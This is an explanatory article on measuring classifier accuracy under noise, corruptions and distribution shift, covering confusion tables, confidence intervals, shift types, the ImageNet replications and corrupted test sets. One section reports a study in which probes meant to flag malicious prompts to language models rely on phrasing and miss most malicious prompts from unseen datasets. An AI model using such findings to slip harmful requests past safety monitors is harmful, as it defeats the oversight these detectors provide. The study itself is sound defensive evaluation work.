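# Classifier accuracy on perturbed and shifted inputs: why a clean test score misleads, and how to measure and report robustness

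## What an accuracy figure measures

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts messages into two, and an image classifier may choose among a thousand kinds of object. The correct class of an input is its label, which a person usually assigns. Developers fit a classifier to one collection of labelled examples, the training set, and then run it on another collection that played no part in the fitting, the test set. Accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier puts in the correct class.

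Test sets usually come from the same source as the training data, but the inputs a classifier receives in use often don't. Photographs may be blurred, customers may misspell words, or a hospital may buy a new scanner. Accuracy can then fall far below the test figure, and that figure alone can't be used to predict the drop. Measuring the drop, or judging someone else's measurement of it, requires knowing what the test figure estimates.

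### The confusion table

Accuracy treats all errors alike. With two classes, one of which (the "positive" class) is usually the thing the user wants to find, a classifier can err in two ways, and a confusion table counts them separately. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through a made-up case with 1,000 inputs, of which 100 are positive:

| | Classifier outputs "positive" | Classifier outputs "negative" |
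|---|---|---|
| Actually positive (100) | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) |
| Actually negative (900) | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) |

Four rates follow from these counts:

- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / all inputs = 890/1,000 = 89%
- Recall, also known as sensitivity or the true-positive rate = TP / (TP + FN) = 80/100 = 80%
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP) = 80/170 = 47%
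- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN) = 90/900 = 10%

This classifier therefore finds four out of five positives, but more than half of its positive predictions are wrong. A reader can't learn either fact from the 89% accuracy alone. With more than two classes, the analyst can make one such table per class, counting that class as positive and all the others as negative.

Accuracy is in fact a weighted average of the classifier's success on the two classes. If π is the prevalence, meaning the share of inputs that are positive, then

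accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate),

which here gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89. When positives are rare, the second term swamps the first. Baygin and colleagues push this to an extreme with 100 positives among 10,000 inputs. A rule that never outputs "positive" reaches 99.0% accuracy. A screening model that catches 80 of the 100 positives reaches only 94.9%, because it also raises 495 false alarms. Anybody choosing by accuracy would pick the useless rule.

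### One distribution

Test inputs are useful mainly for what they indicate about a classifier's accuracy on further inputs. The frequencies with which inputs and their labels occur in a given setting are called a distribution. Nobody can directly observe the accuracy a classifier would have on an endless supply of labelled inputs from that distribution, so test accuracy serves as an estimate of it.

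Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify using a model's accuracy on a test set to estimate its expected accuracy on the distribution the test inputs come from. The test data must be independent of the model, which rules out training on them; each test input must be drawn independently from the same distribution; and there must be enough test inputs. By the law of large numbers, test accuracy is then likely to be close to expected accuracy. These conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. Developers who keep adjusting a model after looking at its test score violate the first condition. The score may still be usable, but the guaranteed margin of error can grow considerably. For data that arrive over time, statisticians can sometimes replace independence with weaker assumptions, such as that the process generating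 the data is stable.

The training set normally comes from the same distribution too. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that the whole method depends on this requirement, which researchers often treat as minor: if training and test inputs share a distribution, every correlation that held during training will hold again at test time. This includes accidental correlations, which is one reason accuracy falls on other distributions. The three conditions support a conclusion only about the distribution that supplied the test set.

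### How uncertain the estimate is

A different random sample from the same distribution would have given a slightly different accuracy. If the test inputs are independent draws, the number of correct answers behaves like the number of heads in a series of tosses of a biased coin, so it follows a binomial distribution. For an observed accuracy p on n inputs, the textbook 95% confidence interval is

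p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

An accuracy of 96.1% on 10,000 inputs has a standard error of √(0.961 × 0.039 / 10,000), or about 0.0019. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.0038, so the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.4 percentage points either way, from 95.7% to 96.5%. If researchers drew many such test sets and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

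This formula misbehaves when the test set is small or the accuracy is close to 100%. For 57 correct answers out of 60 it gives an interval from 89.5% to 100.5%, and no classifier is right more than 100% of the time. The usual remedy is the Wilson interval,

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the midpoint of the Wilson interval as the accuracy one would get by adding about four imaginary inputs to the sample, half of them right and half wrong. This makes no visible difference on 10,000 inputs, but it does on 60. *Beyond Anatomy* (2026), a study of autism classification, gives the Wilson interval for 57 out of 60 as 86.3% to 98.3%, which has a midpoint of 92.3%, compared with the observed accuracy of 95%. A third option, the Clopper–Pearson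 interval, guarantees at least 95% coverage but is often wider than necessary. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook formula for anything below a few hundred test items. Since the Wilson interval takes no extra effort to compute, there is little reason to use the textbook one except for a quick calculation by hand.

Recall and precision are also proportions, so the same formulas apply, but with a different n. For recall, n is the number of actual positives. The screening model above had 10,000 test inputs, enough to estimate its accuracy to within 0.4 percentage points, but only 100 were positive, so the Wilson interval for its 80% recall is much wider, from 71% to 87%.

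Test inputs can also be dependent in ways that are easy to miss. Ten messages from one author resemble each other more than ten messages from ten authors, so they carry less information, and an interval computed as if they were independent is too narrow. Anglin shows in simulations that such data need a correction for the effective number of independent inputs.

All of this concerns sampling error, the chance variation between test sets drawn from one distribution. Accuracy on a new test set can change by much more than that. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes. They took images from the same larger source and followed the original selection procedure as closely as they could. A wide ResNet, a widely used kind of neural network, scored 95.9% on the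 original test set (interval 95.5% to 96.3%) and 89.7% on the new one (interval 88.3% to 91.0%).

The first interval was valid, but a confidence interval covers only sampling error. Recht and colleagues divide the gap between accuracy on the old and new test sets into three parts: the effect of years of tuning models against the old test set, the effect of any difference between the two distributions, and sampling error. They attribute most of the drop to the difference in distributions, partly because later models, which had the most opportunity to adapt to the old test set, lost less accuracy than earlier ones.

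### Distribution shift

If two test sets built by the same procedure can differ this much, sets from different sources can differ more. Write x for an input, y for its label, and P(x, y) for how often the pair occurs. In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012) define dataset shift, also called distribution shift, as any difference between P(x, y) in training and P(x, y) where the classifier is used.

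The joint frequency factors in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x) = P(x | y) P(y).

P(x) describes which inputs occur, and P(y) describes how common each class is. P(y | x) is the labelling rule, the probability of each label given the input, and P(x | y) describes what members of a class look like. The three standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. The examples below follow *Distribution Shift*, from the documentation of DataEval, a software library for checking datasets.

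| Kind | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y \| x) | A vehicle detector that learned from clear daytime images has to work in fog |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x \| y) | Targets made up half of the training images and are rare in the field |
| Concept shift | P(y \| x) | P(x) | A new labelling standard moves some vehicles to another class |

Under label shift, the class frequencies change, and P(y | x) generally changes with them, as *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) explains. This is easy to miss because the definitions of the classes stay the same. For example, a cough is more likely to be influenza in January than in July, even though influenza produces the same cough in both months.

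A change in prevalence alone can drastically alter a confusion table. Baygin and colleagues kept recall at 80% and the false-positive rate at 10% while lowering prevalence from 50% to 0.1%. Precision fell from 88.9% to 0.8%, but accuracy rose from 85% to 90% because the classifier was more accurate on negatives, which now made up almost all the inputs. A real classifier's recall and false-positive rate may also change when prevalence does, so this calculation isolates the effect of prevalence and does not predict results in any particular deployment.

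Moreno-Torres and colleagues tie the kinds of shift to cause and effect. They use the term covariate shift only for problems where the input determines the label, such as credit card fraud, where a user's behaviour determines whether a transaction is fraudulent. Label shift, which they call prior probability shift, belongs to problems where the label produces the input, as a disease produces symptoms. In these problems, concept shift means that P(x | y) changes while P(y) stays the same, as when a disease begins to present differently. Many real shifts are mixtures. Data alone may not show which kind has occurred. Under the assumptions of *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), data cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift.

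Names for the types of shift are used inconsistently. Label shift is also called target shift or global drift. Among the definitions of covariate shift that Moreno-Torres and colleagues collected, several require P(y | x) to stay fixed and one requires it to change. It is therefore safer to check the formula a paper gives than to rely on the term it uses.

### Corruptions, worst-case perturbations and natural shifts

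Shifted data also differ in how they arise. Sometimes the tester creates them by applying a perturbation, which is a change to an input that should not alter its correct label. A corruption is a perturbation that imitates ordinary degradation, such as the random noise a camera produces in poor light. The noise added to a photograph does not depend on which classifier will see it. To find a worst-case perturbation, the tester searches, within a stated limit, for a change that makes a particular classifier err, for instance by adjusting a photograph's pixel values by tiny amounts until the predicted label changes.

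*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) treats the difference between corruptions and adversarial attacks as one between average-case and worst-case performance. A classifier that handles most random noise may still fail on noise designed to fool it, so a good score on corruptions is no evidence of safety against an attacker. The paper also observes that "robustness" in the literature often means only the worst-case kind. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind was tested.

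In a natural shift, the inputs come from somewhere else and nobody has altered them. The new CIFAR-10 test set is a mild example. Recht and colleagues also built a new test set for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. The model that scored highest on the original ImageNet test set, at 82.9%, scored 72.2% on the new one.

### Accuracy drift

Clean data are unmodified, labelled test inputs from the same source as the training data. Accuracy drift is accuracy on clean data minus accuracy on shifted data, in percentage points. For the wide ResNet on CIFAR-10, it is 95.9 − 89.7 = 6.2 points. Positive drift means a loss of accuracy, but drift can also be negative, as in the label-shift example, where accuracy rose by five points while precision fell sharply.

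When accuracy is high, a small drop in percentage points can be a large relative increase in errors. The same 6.2 points take the error rate from 4.1% to 10.3%, or two and a half times as many mistakes. Drift is also less certain than either accuracy, because it combines the sampling errors of both. The new CIFAR-10 set has only 2,000 images, so the 6.2 points are uncertain by about 1.4. When the shifted data are perturbed copies of the clean inputs, the two accuracies are not independent, so tests on paired predictions are better.

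People who monitor classifiers in operation use "drift" differently, usually to mean change over time. The US FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* defines data drift as change over time in the inputs that a deployed model receives. Stanford HAI's *What is Model Drift?* uses the word for the decline in performance itself. In research on data streams, concept drift is any change over time in P(x, y), as in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026), which makes it broader than concept shift. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) criticizes the interchangeable use of "concept drift" and "data drift". Accuracy drift in the sense used here does not require change over time, since a tester can blur a test set and measure the drift immediately.

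The difference matters in practice because most drift detectors do not measure accuracy. Those in DataEval typically test whether a batch of incoming inputs has the same distribution as a reference set, and return a p-value. Their great advantage is that they need no labels. But a change in lighting can trigger one even if every prediction remains correct, and a detector that looks only at inputs cannot detect a pure concept shift, where P(x) stays the same.

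## Why accuracy changes when the inputs change

A classifier in use is normally a fixed program that gives the same output for the same input. If its accuracy differs between two settings by more than chance would explain, either the inputs or their correct labels have changed. It's worth finding the cause before choosing a repair, because retraining on a better sample helps with some causes, while others limit how accurate any classifier can be.

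### A different mix of inputs

The simplest cause is a change in how often easy and hard inputs occur. Suppose an image classifier is right about 98% of clear images and 60% of dim ones. On a test set in which 5% of the images are dim, its accuracy is

0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%.

Someone then installs it at a site where 40% of the images are dim:

0.60 × 98% + 0.40 × 60% = 82.8%.

Accuracy has fallen by 13.3 points, although the classifier is as accurate as before on clear images and on dim ones. It fell because the share of dim images grew by 0.35, and the classifier is 38 points less accurate on them (0.35 × 38 = 13.3). *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this case as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their shares change.

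A tester can predict this kind of drop from clean data if she has recorded accuracy separately for each group, but the prediction may be rough. In a test set of 1,000 images, 5% is only 50 dim images, so the 60% accuracy on them has a margin of error of nearly 14 points. That adds less than one point of uncertainty to the accuracy on the whole test set, but more than five points to the forecast for the new site. The forecast also assumes that dim images are similar in both places. If the new site is darker than anything in the test set, the 60% no longer applies.

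### The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet replications

Often the group that has grown has no name. The new CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets built by Recht and colleagues are a well-studied example, although the team built them to test whether about a decade of tuning models against the original test sets had inflated the scores.

For CIFAR-10, the team drew new images from Tiny Images, the larger collection behind the original, and matched the keywords that made up each class. Two team members, both graduate students, did the labelling that students had done for the original. For ImageNet, the team collected photographs uploaded to Flickr in roughly the same period as the originals. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, then picked out the images of a given class from grids of 48. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency. The team also measured this for some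 of the original images, then chose 10,000 new images in total so that the spread of selection frequencies within each class was similar to that of the originals.

Every model lost accuracy, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss equaled about five years of progress in the field.

Later models didn't lose the most accuracy, as they should have if overuse of the old test sets were the cause. On CIFAR-10 the best model fell by 2.9 points, from 98.4% to 95.5%, while a method that predates modern neural networks fell by 12.5, from 85.6% to 73.1%. On ImageNet old and new models lost similar amounts, and on both datasets a model's old accuracy closely predicted its new accuracy. Neither retuning the models nor training them on part of the new data explained the drop. Overuse could still explain the results if tuning had inflated every model's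 score by about the same amount. Recht and colleagues concede this, and think that ruling it out would probably take a test set drawn at random from the original distribution, which they didn't have.

Their explanation was that the new images were slightly harder. To see how much the choice of images mattered, they made three ImageNet test sets from the same pool of candidates.

| How the team chose images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
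|---|---|---|
| To match the original selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Selection frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often selected in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The team reviewed all three sets by hand to remove wrong labels, but average accuracy still varied by 14 points across them. Anyone who had built only the third set would have reported no drop.

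The first set was supposed to be as easy as the original, which had an average selection frequency of 0.71. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) showed in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that it was harder. Each selection frequency came from about ten workers, so it was noisy, and choosing images by a noisy measurement introduces a bias. They compare this to flipping every coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that come up heads each time. The chosen coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they are still fair. The Flickr candidates probably included many more doubtful images than ImageNet, which had already been filtered, so a candidate's high selection frequency was more likely to be due to luck.

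Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this difference reduced the accuracy drop from 11.7 (± 1.0) points to 3.6 (± 1.5). The result depends on how the noise is modeled, and two simpler corrections leave drops of 4.6 and 5.7 points. By all three estimates, at least half of the ImageNet drop came from the new set's larger share of images that people also found doubtful. The correction covers only ImageNet, so it doesn't explain the losses on CIFAR-10.

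Photographs with several objects also contribute to the drop, since ImageNet accepts only one label per image. A model that names the lamp in a picture labelled "desk" gets no credit. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) found two or more valid labels for about 48% of the new ImageNet images. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes a substantial part of the drop to the larger number of such images in the new set. That part should not be added to the eight points that Engstrom and colleagues explain, because workers may well select these images less often, in which case the two explanations overlap.

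### Cues that hold only in the training source

When only the mix of inputs changes, the classifier remains as accurate as before on each kind of input. The problem is worse when the classifier has learned to rely on a feature that is linked to the right answer only in the data it was built on. Suppose an office scans its invoices on one machine and its letters on another, and a faint grey margin appears on 95% of the invoices and 5% of the letters. A classifier that looks only at the margin is 95% accurate. A test set from the same office won't reveal the problem, because the margins follow the same pattern there. In an office that scans equal numbers of invoices and letters on a single machine, the classifier's accuracy is 50%. In an office that uses the two machines the other way round, it is 5%, far worse than guessing.

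*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. A low score on shifted data can result from a shortcut but doesn't prove that the classifier uses one. To prove it, the tester has to change the suspected cue and the real content separately.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, did this for detectors of malicious prompts. The detectors were probes, small classifiers that take as input the internal numbers a language model computes while reading a text. If these numbers differ between harmful and harmless requests, a probe could flag the harmful ones with little computation. The team trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. The harmless examples came from Alpaca, a collection of ordinary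 instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. This gave 14 probes, which the team tested on held-out prompts from the training sources and then on three unseen datasets.

| Test prompts | Content | What "accuracy" means here | Range over the 14 probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out, same sources | Both classes | Accuracy | 98.8–100.0% |
| Dolly | Harmless only | Share of harmless prompts let through | 79.2–95.2% |
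| HarmBench | Malicious only | Recall | 0.0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | Malicious only | Recall | 0.4–43.4% |

The third column matters because accuracy on a test set of only malicious prompts is the detection rate, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100%. The detection rate depends on the threshold, the score above which a probe outputs "malicious". If all scores are lower on a new dataset, the detection rate can fall to zero even though every malicious prompt still scores higher than every harmless one. Lowering the threshold would then fix the detector. So we can't conclude from the near-zero figures alone that the probes could no longer tell the two classes apart.

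Nine of the 14 probes flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the malicious HarmBench prompts. The probe trained on ForbiddenQuestions for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model flagged 10.2% of Dolly and none of HarmBench. A misplaced threshold alone can't produce this result, because if malicious prompts generally scored higher, any threshold would flag at least as large a share of them as of harmless prompts. Some of the nine margins are small, and the other five probes flagged a larger share of HarmBench than of Dolly. A test set with both classes, and a measure of how well the scores rank them, would have shown how much of the collapse was due to the threshold.

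Every Alpaca prompt in the training data was harmless and every prompt from the other source was malicious, so a probe could easily learn to classify prompts correctly by recognising which dataset they came from. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) warns of this shortcut with single-class datasets, and lists AdvBench and HarmBench among them.

Wang and colleagues then ran controls to find out what the probes had learned:

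- **Word counts.** A naive Bayes classifier, which uses only the frequencies of words and short word sequences, reached 84% to 100% on held-out prompts from the training sources, and usually more than 95%. High accuracy there evidently requires no grasp of meaning. This doesn't show that the probes used the same cues.
- **Same phrasing, harmless content.** GPT-4o, a language model, replaced the harmful words in malicious prompts, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct answer was now "harmless". Probes that had scored 98.6% or more on the originals got only 8% to 37% of the cleaned versions right, so they flagged most of them.
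- **New phrasing, same harmless content.** GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts. On two datasets where accuracy had fallen to between 21% and 37%, it recovered to between 83% and 100%.
- **Alarming words in harmless questions.** On questions such as "How to kill a Python process", the probes raised false alarms 40% to 80% of the time.

The second and third controls together are good evidence that phrasing drove the predictions, since the content was harmless in both. However, the cleaned prompts are sometimes odd English, which might itself affect a probe. The recovery after rewording is also what one would expect from a probe that labels most unfamiliar text harmless, as these probes did with HarmBench. But that too would mean that the probes had learned what particular datasets look like. Probes on earlier layers of the network failed in the same way, as did other types of classifier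 in the cleaned-prompt test.

### Lost information

Some perturbations remove information needed to classify the input. Suppose we blur images of the ten digits, all equally common, until a 3 looks exactly like an 8. The best any classifier can do is get the other eight digits right and guess between these two, which gives 80% + 10% = 90%. A drop from 99% to 90% on these images therefore doesn't indicate a flaw in the classifier.

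The most accurate possible classifier assigns each input x its most probable label. Its accuracy is the average of max_y P(y | x) over all inputs. Blurring images can lower this maximum accuracy but can't raise it, because a classifier for clear images can blur them first and then apply the best classifier for blurred images.

Nobody knows the highest achievable accuracy on real photographs, but human accuracy gives a rough idea of it. If people can still label the perturbed inputs correctly, the necessary information is still there and the classifier is at fault. If they can't, the information may still be there, because a classifier may pick up details that people miss. The label itself may also be partly arbitrary. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that for nearly a third of the ImageNet photographs with several objects, the official label isn't the object that people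 consider the main one, so even a perfect view of such a photograph doesn't reveal which object the dataset's makers intended.

The same check works on the malicious-prompt probes. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the language models directly whether a prompt was harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 99.8% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts correctly. The prompts therefore contained enough information, and the labels followed a rule the models could apply, so the failure came from the probes.

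### A different labelling rule

The correct label for the same input can also change, which is known in the standard taxonomy as concept shift. In the extreme case, if someone swaps the two class names, a 98% accurate binary classifier becomes 2% accurate although the inputs are unchanged. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists more ordinary causes, such as changes in measurement error or user behaviour.

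A subtler cause is a relevant fact missing from the classifier's inputs. For example, a classifier might predict whether people of a certain age have a job. In each of two states, 70% of graduates and 40% of non-graduates are employed, but the inputs don't include whether someone is a graduate.

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of graduates | 20% | 60% |
| Share employed | 46% | 58% |
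| Accuracy of always answering "not employed" | 54% | 42% |
| Accuracy if the classifier also knows education | 62% | 66% |

In state A the best prediction is "not employed", but in state B that prediction is wrong more often than right. Without education among the inputs, the labelling rule differs between the states, because people with identical records have different chances of being employed. Adding education makes the rule the same in both states, and only the mix of people differs.

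How often the labelling rule changes depends on the type of data. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) observes that in computer vision it is usually the inputs that change, because people label different images consistently. In tabular data, the labelling rule often changes because variables are missing.

### Splitting a drop by cause

With labelled data from both settings, an analyst can estimate how much of a drop in accuracy came from changed inputs and how much from a changed labelling rule. Suppose P is the old setting and Q is the new one, and R_P(x) and R_Q(x) are the classifier's error rates on inputs like x in each. The classifier gives the same answer to x in both settings, so these rates can differ only if the labelling rule has changed. E_P[…] denotes an average over the inputs that occur in P.

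The obvious method is to change one thing at a time. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) gives the standard formula, which in this notation is

drop = (E_Q[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_Q[R_P]).

The first bracket is the effect of changing the inputs while keeping the old labelling rule, and the second is the effect of then changing the rule. E_Q[R_P] is the difficult term because it requires the old error rate on the new inputs. If some of those inputs never occurred in the old setting, there are no data on how people would have labelled them there.

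Cai and colleagues avoid this by comparing the labelling rules only on inputs that are common in both settings. They define a shared distribution S, in which the frequency of x is proportional to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p(x) and q(x) are its frequencies in the two settings. The drop then has three parts:

drop = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q]).

The middle bracket is the effect of the labelling rule. The first is large if the new setting has more of the inputs that were already hard in the old one, and the last is large if the classifier does badly on inputs that were rare or absent before. To estimate all this, the analyst:

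1. trains a second classifier to tell which setting an input came from, which requires no labels;
2. gives each old input a weight equal to the estimated probability that it came from the new setting, and each new input the reverse, so that inputs typical of only one setting count for little (with an adjustment if the two samples differ in size);
3. computes the original classifier's weighted error rate on both samples, and takes the differences.

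For the clear and dim images, the shared distribution has 10.8% dim images. The three parts of the 13.3-point drop are 2.2, 0 and 11.1 points, so the method correctly finds no change in the labelling rule. Now suppose that the new site also adopts a different labelling standard, which lowers accuracy on dim images from 60% to 50%. Overall accuracy there becomes 78.8%, a drop of 17.3 points, and the two methods divide it differently:

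| Method | Changed inputs | Changed labelling rule |
|---|---|---|
| One change at a time | 13.3 points | 4.0 points |
| Shared distribution | 2.2 + 14.0 = 16.2 points | 1.1 points |

Both methods are valid, but the first measures the effect of the new standard where 40% of images are dim, and the second where 10.8% are. A statement such as "a quarter of the drop came from labelling" therefore means little unless the analyst names the method. Cai and colleagues report that their qualitative conclusions changed little when they used other definitions of the shared distribution.

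Splitting an accuracy drop by cause is useful mainly for choosing a repair. An employment classifier trained on census records from West Virginia, with education deliberately left out, was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in the labelling rule, which would prompt an analyst to look for a missing variable. A new model that included education reached 70% in Maryland without any training data from that state.

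In two further tests, the training data had too many people aged 25 or under, whose employment is easier to predict because most are still studying. When the training data included nobody over 25, the largest part of the drop in accuracy came from unfamiliar inputs. Collecting data on all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data included some older people but too few, more of the drop came from familiar but hard inputs, and reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

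The method also helped explain why domain-adversarial training gave no better accuracy than ordinary training on new satellite photographs of land use. Domain-adversarial training makes a neural network represent old and new inputs so similarly that a second classifier can't tell them apart. This reduced the part of the accuracy drop due to changed inputs, but the relation between the network's representation and the correct labels became less stable.

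All these figures are averages, which can hide a group for which accuracy has fallen sharply. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* therefore proposes searching for subgroups with a large drop in accuracy, and then for the variables that explain the drop. An expert decides beforehand how large the subgroup and the drop must be to matter.

### How far accuracy can fall

Splitting a drop requires labels from the new setting. Without them, one might hope to measure how different the two distributions are and work out the largest possible drop. There is a simple theorem of this kind. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference in frequency that any set of labelled inputs shows between them:

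TV(P, Q) = max |P(A) − Q(A)|, over all sets A.

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The labelled inputs that a classifier gets right are one such set, and the frequency of this set is the classifier's accuracy. It follows that

|accuracy on P − accuracy on Q| ≤ TV(P, Q).

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) proves a version of the bound with separate terms for the inputs and the labelling rule. *On the Theoretical Equivalence of Several Trade-Off Curves Assessing Statistical Proximity* (Siry, Webster and colleagues, 2020) states the bound for inputs and labels together, as here. Both papers define the distance as twice the usual one, so their bounds look weaker.

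The theorem is of little use for predicting how far accuracy will drop. In the dim-image example, before any change in labelling, the distance is 0.35, the increase in the share of dim images. Under the bound, accuracy could fall from 96.1% to as low as 61.1%, but it actually falls to 82.8%. Only a classifier that was right about every clear image and wrong about every dim one would lose the full 35 points. The bound is usually even looser on real data. If a new camera stamps a tiny mark in the corner of every picture, and no old picture has one, the distance is 1 and the bound rules out no drop, even if the classifier ignores the mark.

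The distance is also hard to measure, because it can't be estimated accurately from a finite sample without assumptions about the distributions, as Ben-David and colleagues point out. They replace it with a smaller distance, which considers only the sets of inputs on which two classifiers of a given type could disagree. An analyst can approximate this smaller distance without labels by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new. Using it adds a term to the bound, which is the lowest combined error that any single classifier of that type can achieve across both settings. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) describes this term as impossible to estimate, and it can be large if the labelling rule has changed. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, judge that earlier bounds on the error of neural networks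 under shift are vacuous in practice.

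## Building a perturbed or shifted test set

Theory gives little indication of how far accuracy will fall, so the usual way to find out is to build a shifted test set and count the errors. The tester should first describe the expected change in more detail than "noisy images", specifying what will differ, by how much and how often, and what will stay the same.

Suppose a company trained an invoice sorter on flatbed scans and is about to accept photographs from customers' phones. It might write down that it expects tilt of up to 15 degrees and uneven lighting in half of the photographs, with the same mix of documents and the same filing rules. The tester would then test tilts up to 15 degrees and give unevenly lit photographs half the weight in any average. Because the filing rules stay the same, the tester can reuse existing labels.

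### Where the inputs come from

| Source of test inputs | Realism | Labels | Clean copy of each input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt existing inputs | Limited to effects that someone has programmed | Carried over | Yes |
| Generate new images | Often high | Set by the prompt, but need checking | Only from the same generator |
| Collect natural data | High | People must assign them | No |
| Hold out a whole source | High, if the sources are real | Already there | No |

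Corrupting existing inputs takes the least work, and the tester can attribute any change in the predictions to the corruption by comparing them with those for the clean copies. Natural data are closer to the inputs the classifier will receive, but the camera, the lighting and the subject may all change at once, so the cause of a drop is harder to identify. If the change has already begun, a small natural sample is often the better choice. With 400 labelled inputs from the new site, a tester can estimate an accuracy of about 85% to within 3.5 percentage points.

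Image generators offer a compromise. In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) trained small add-ons for the generator Stable Diffusion. Each add-on gradually strengthens one effect, such as snow, while roughly preserving the object's shape. The team published images with 14 such effects at five strengths. But generated images already differ from real photographs before any effect is added. A ResNet-50, a common image classifier, got 68% of ordinary generated images right, and 74% after the team adjusted the generator to imitate ImageNet. Accuracy on generated images with snow should therefore be compared with accuracy on generated images without it.

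### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P

ImageNet-C is the standard example of a corrupted test set. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* introduced it, applying 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity to ImageNet's validation images, which researchers use as a test set. This gives 75 corrupted versions of every image. The paper also provides four extra types of corruption for developers to use while tuning a model.

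| Category | Corruptions in the test | Extra type for tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Speckle noise |
| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Gaussian blur |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Spatter |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression | Saturation |

The programs add random variation where possible, so each photograph gets its own fog cloud. The designers saved the results as lightly compressed JPEG files, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. A tester who recreates the corruptions in code but skips the compression is running a slightly different test. The 3.75 million images come from only 50,000 photographs, so a confidence interval that treats every image as independent will be far too narrow.

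ImageNet-P tests whether predictions stay the same under changes so small that they should make no difference. It has ten types of perturbation, and each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames that starts from a clean photograph. In the two noise types, every later frame is the clean photograph with a little fresh noise. In the others, each frame slightly alters the one before it, for example by sliding the picture one pixel sideways. The tester counts flips, meaning changes in the predicted label.

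Developers should not train on the corruptions in either test, and those who do should say so. The score is supposed to indicate how a model will handle corruptions it wasn't trained on, and a model trained on these 15 types may do well on them but badly on others. Developers may still train with other distortions and with routine cropping and mirroring.

### What synthetic corruptions leave out

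Every image in ImageNet-C shows the same object as its clean original, from the same angle and against the same background. The class frequencies and labels are also the same. Such a test therefore can't measure the effect of label shift or of a new labelling rule, however many corruptions it includes.

Painting an effect onto an existing image also reproduces only part of how real inputs change. Snowflakes painted over a July photograph of a dog don't add the coats, sledges and grey light of a real winter scene. Dünkel and colleagues trained a separate add-on for each class and effect so that their images would include these details. This makes the images more realistic, but a drop in accuracy may then come from added details such as sledges rather than from the snow itself.

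A filter such as blur can't reproduce every change in the input, for example a toy dog in place of a real one. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all of ImageNet's validation images and noted where the object was a toy, a drawing or some other imitation. EfficientNetV2, an image classifier, correctly classified 79.0% of the 410 single-label images of this kind, compared with 88.8% of all single-label images. A corruption test is better at isolating one suspected cause, so it is a good follow-up when accuracy has dropped on natural data.

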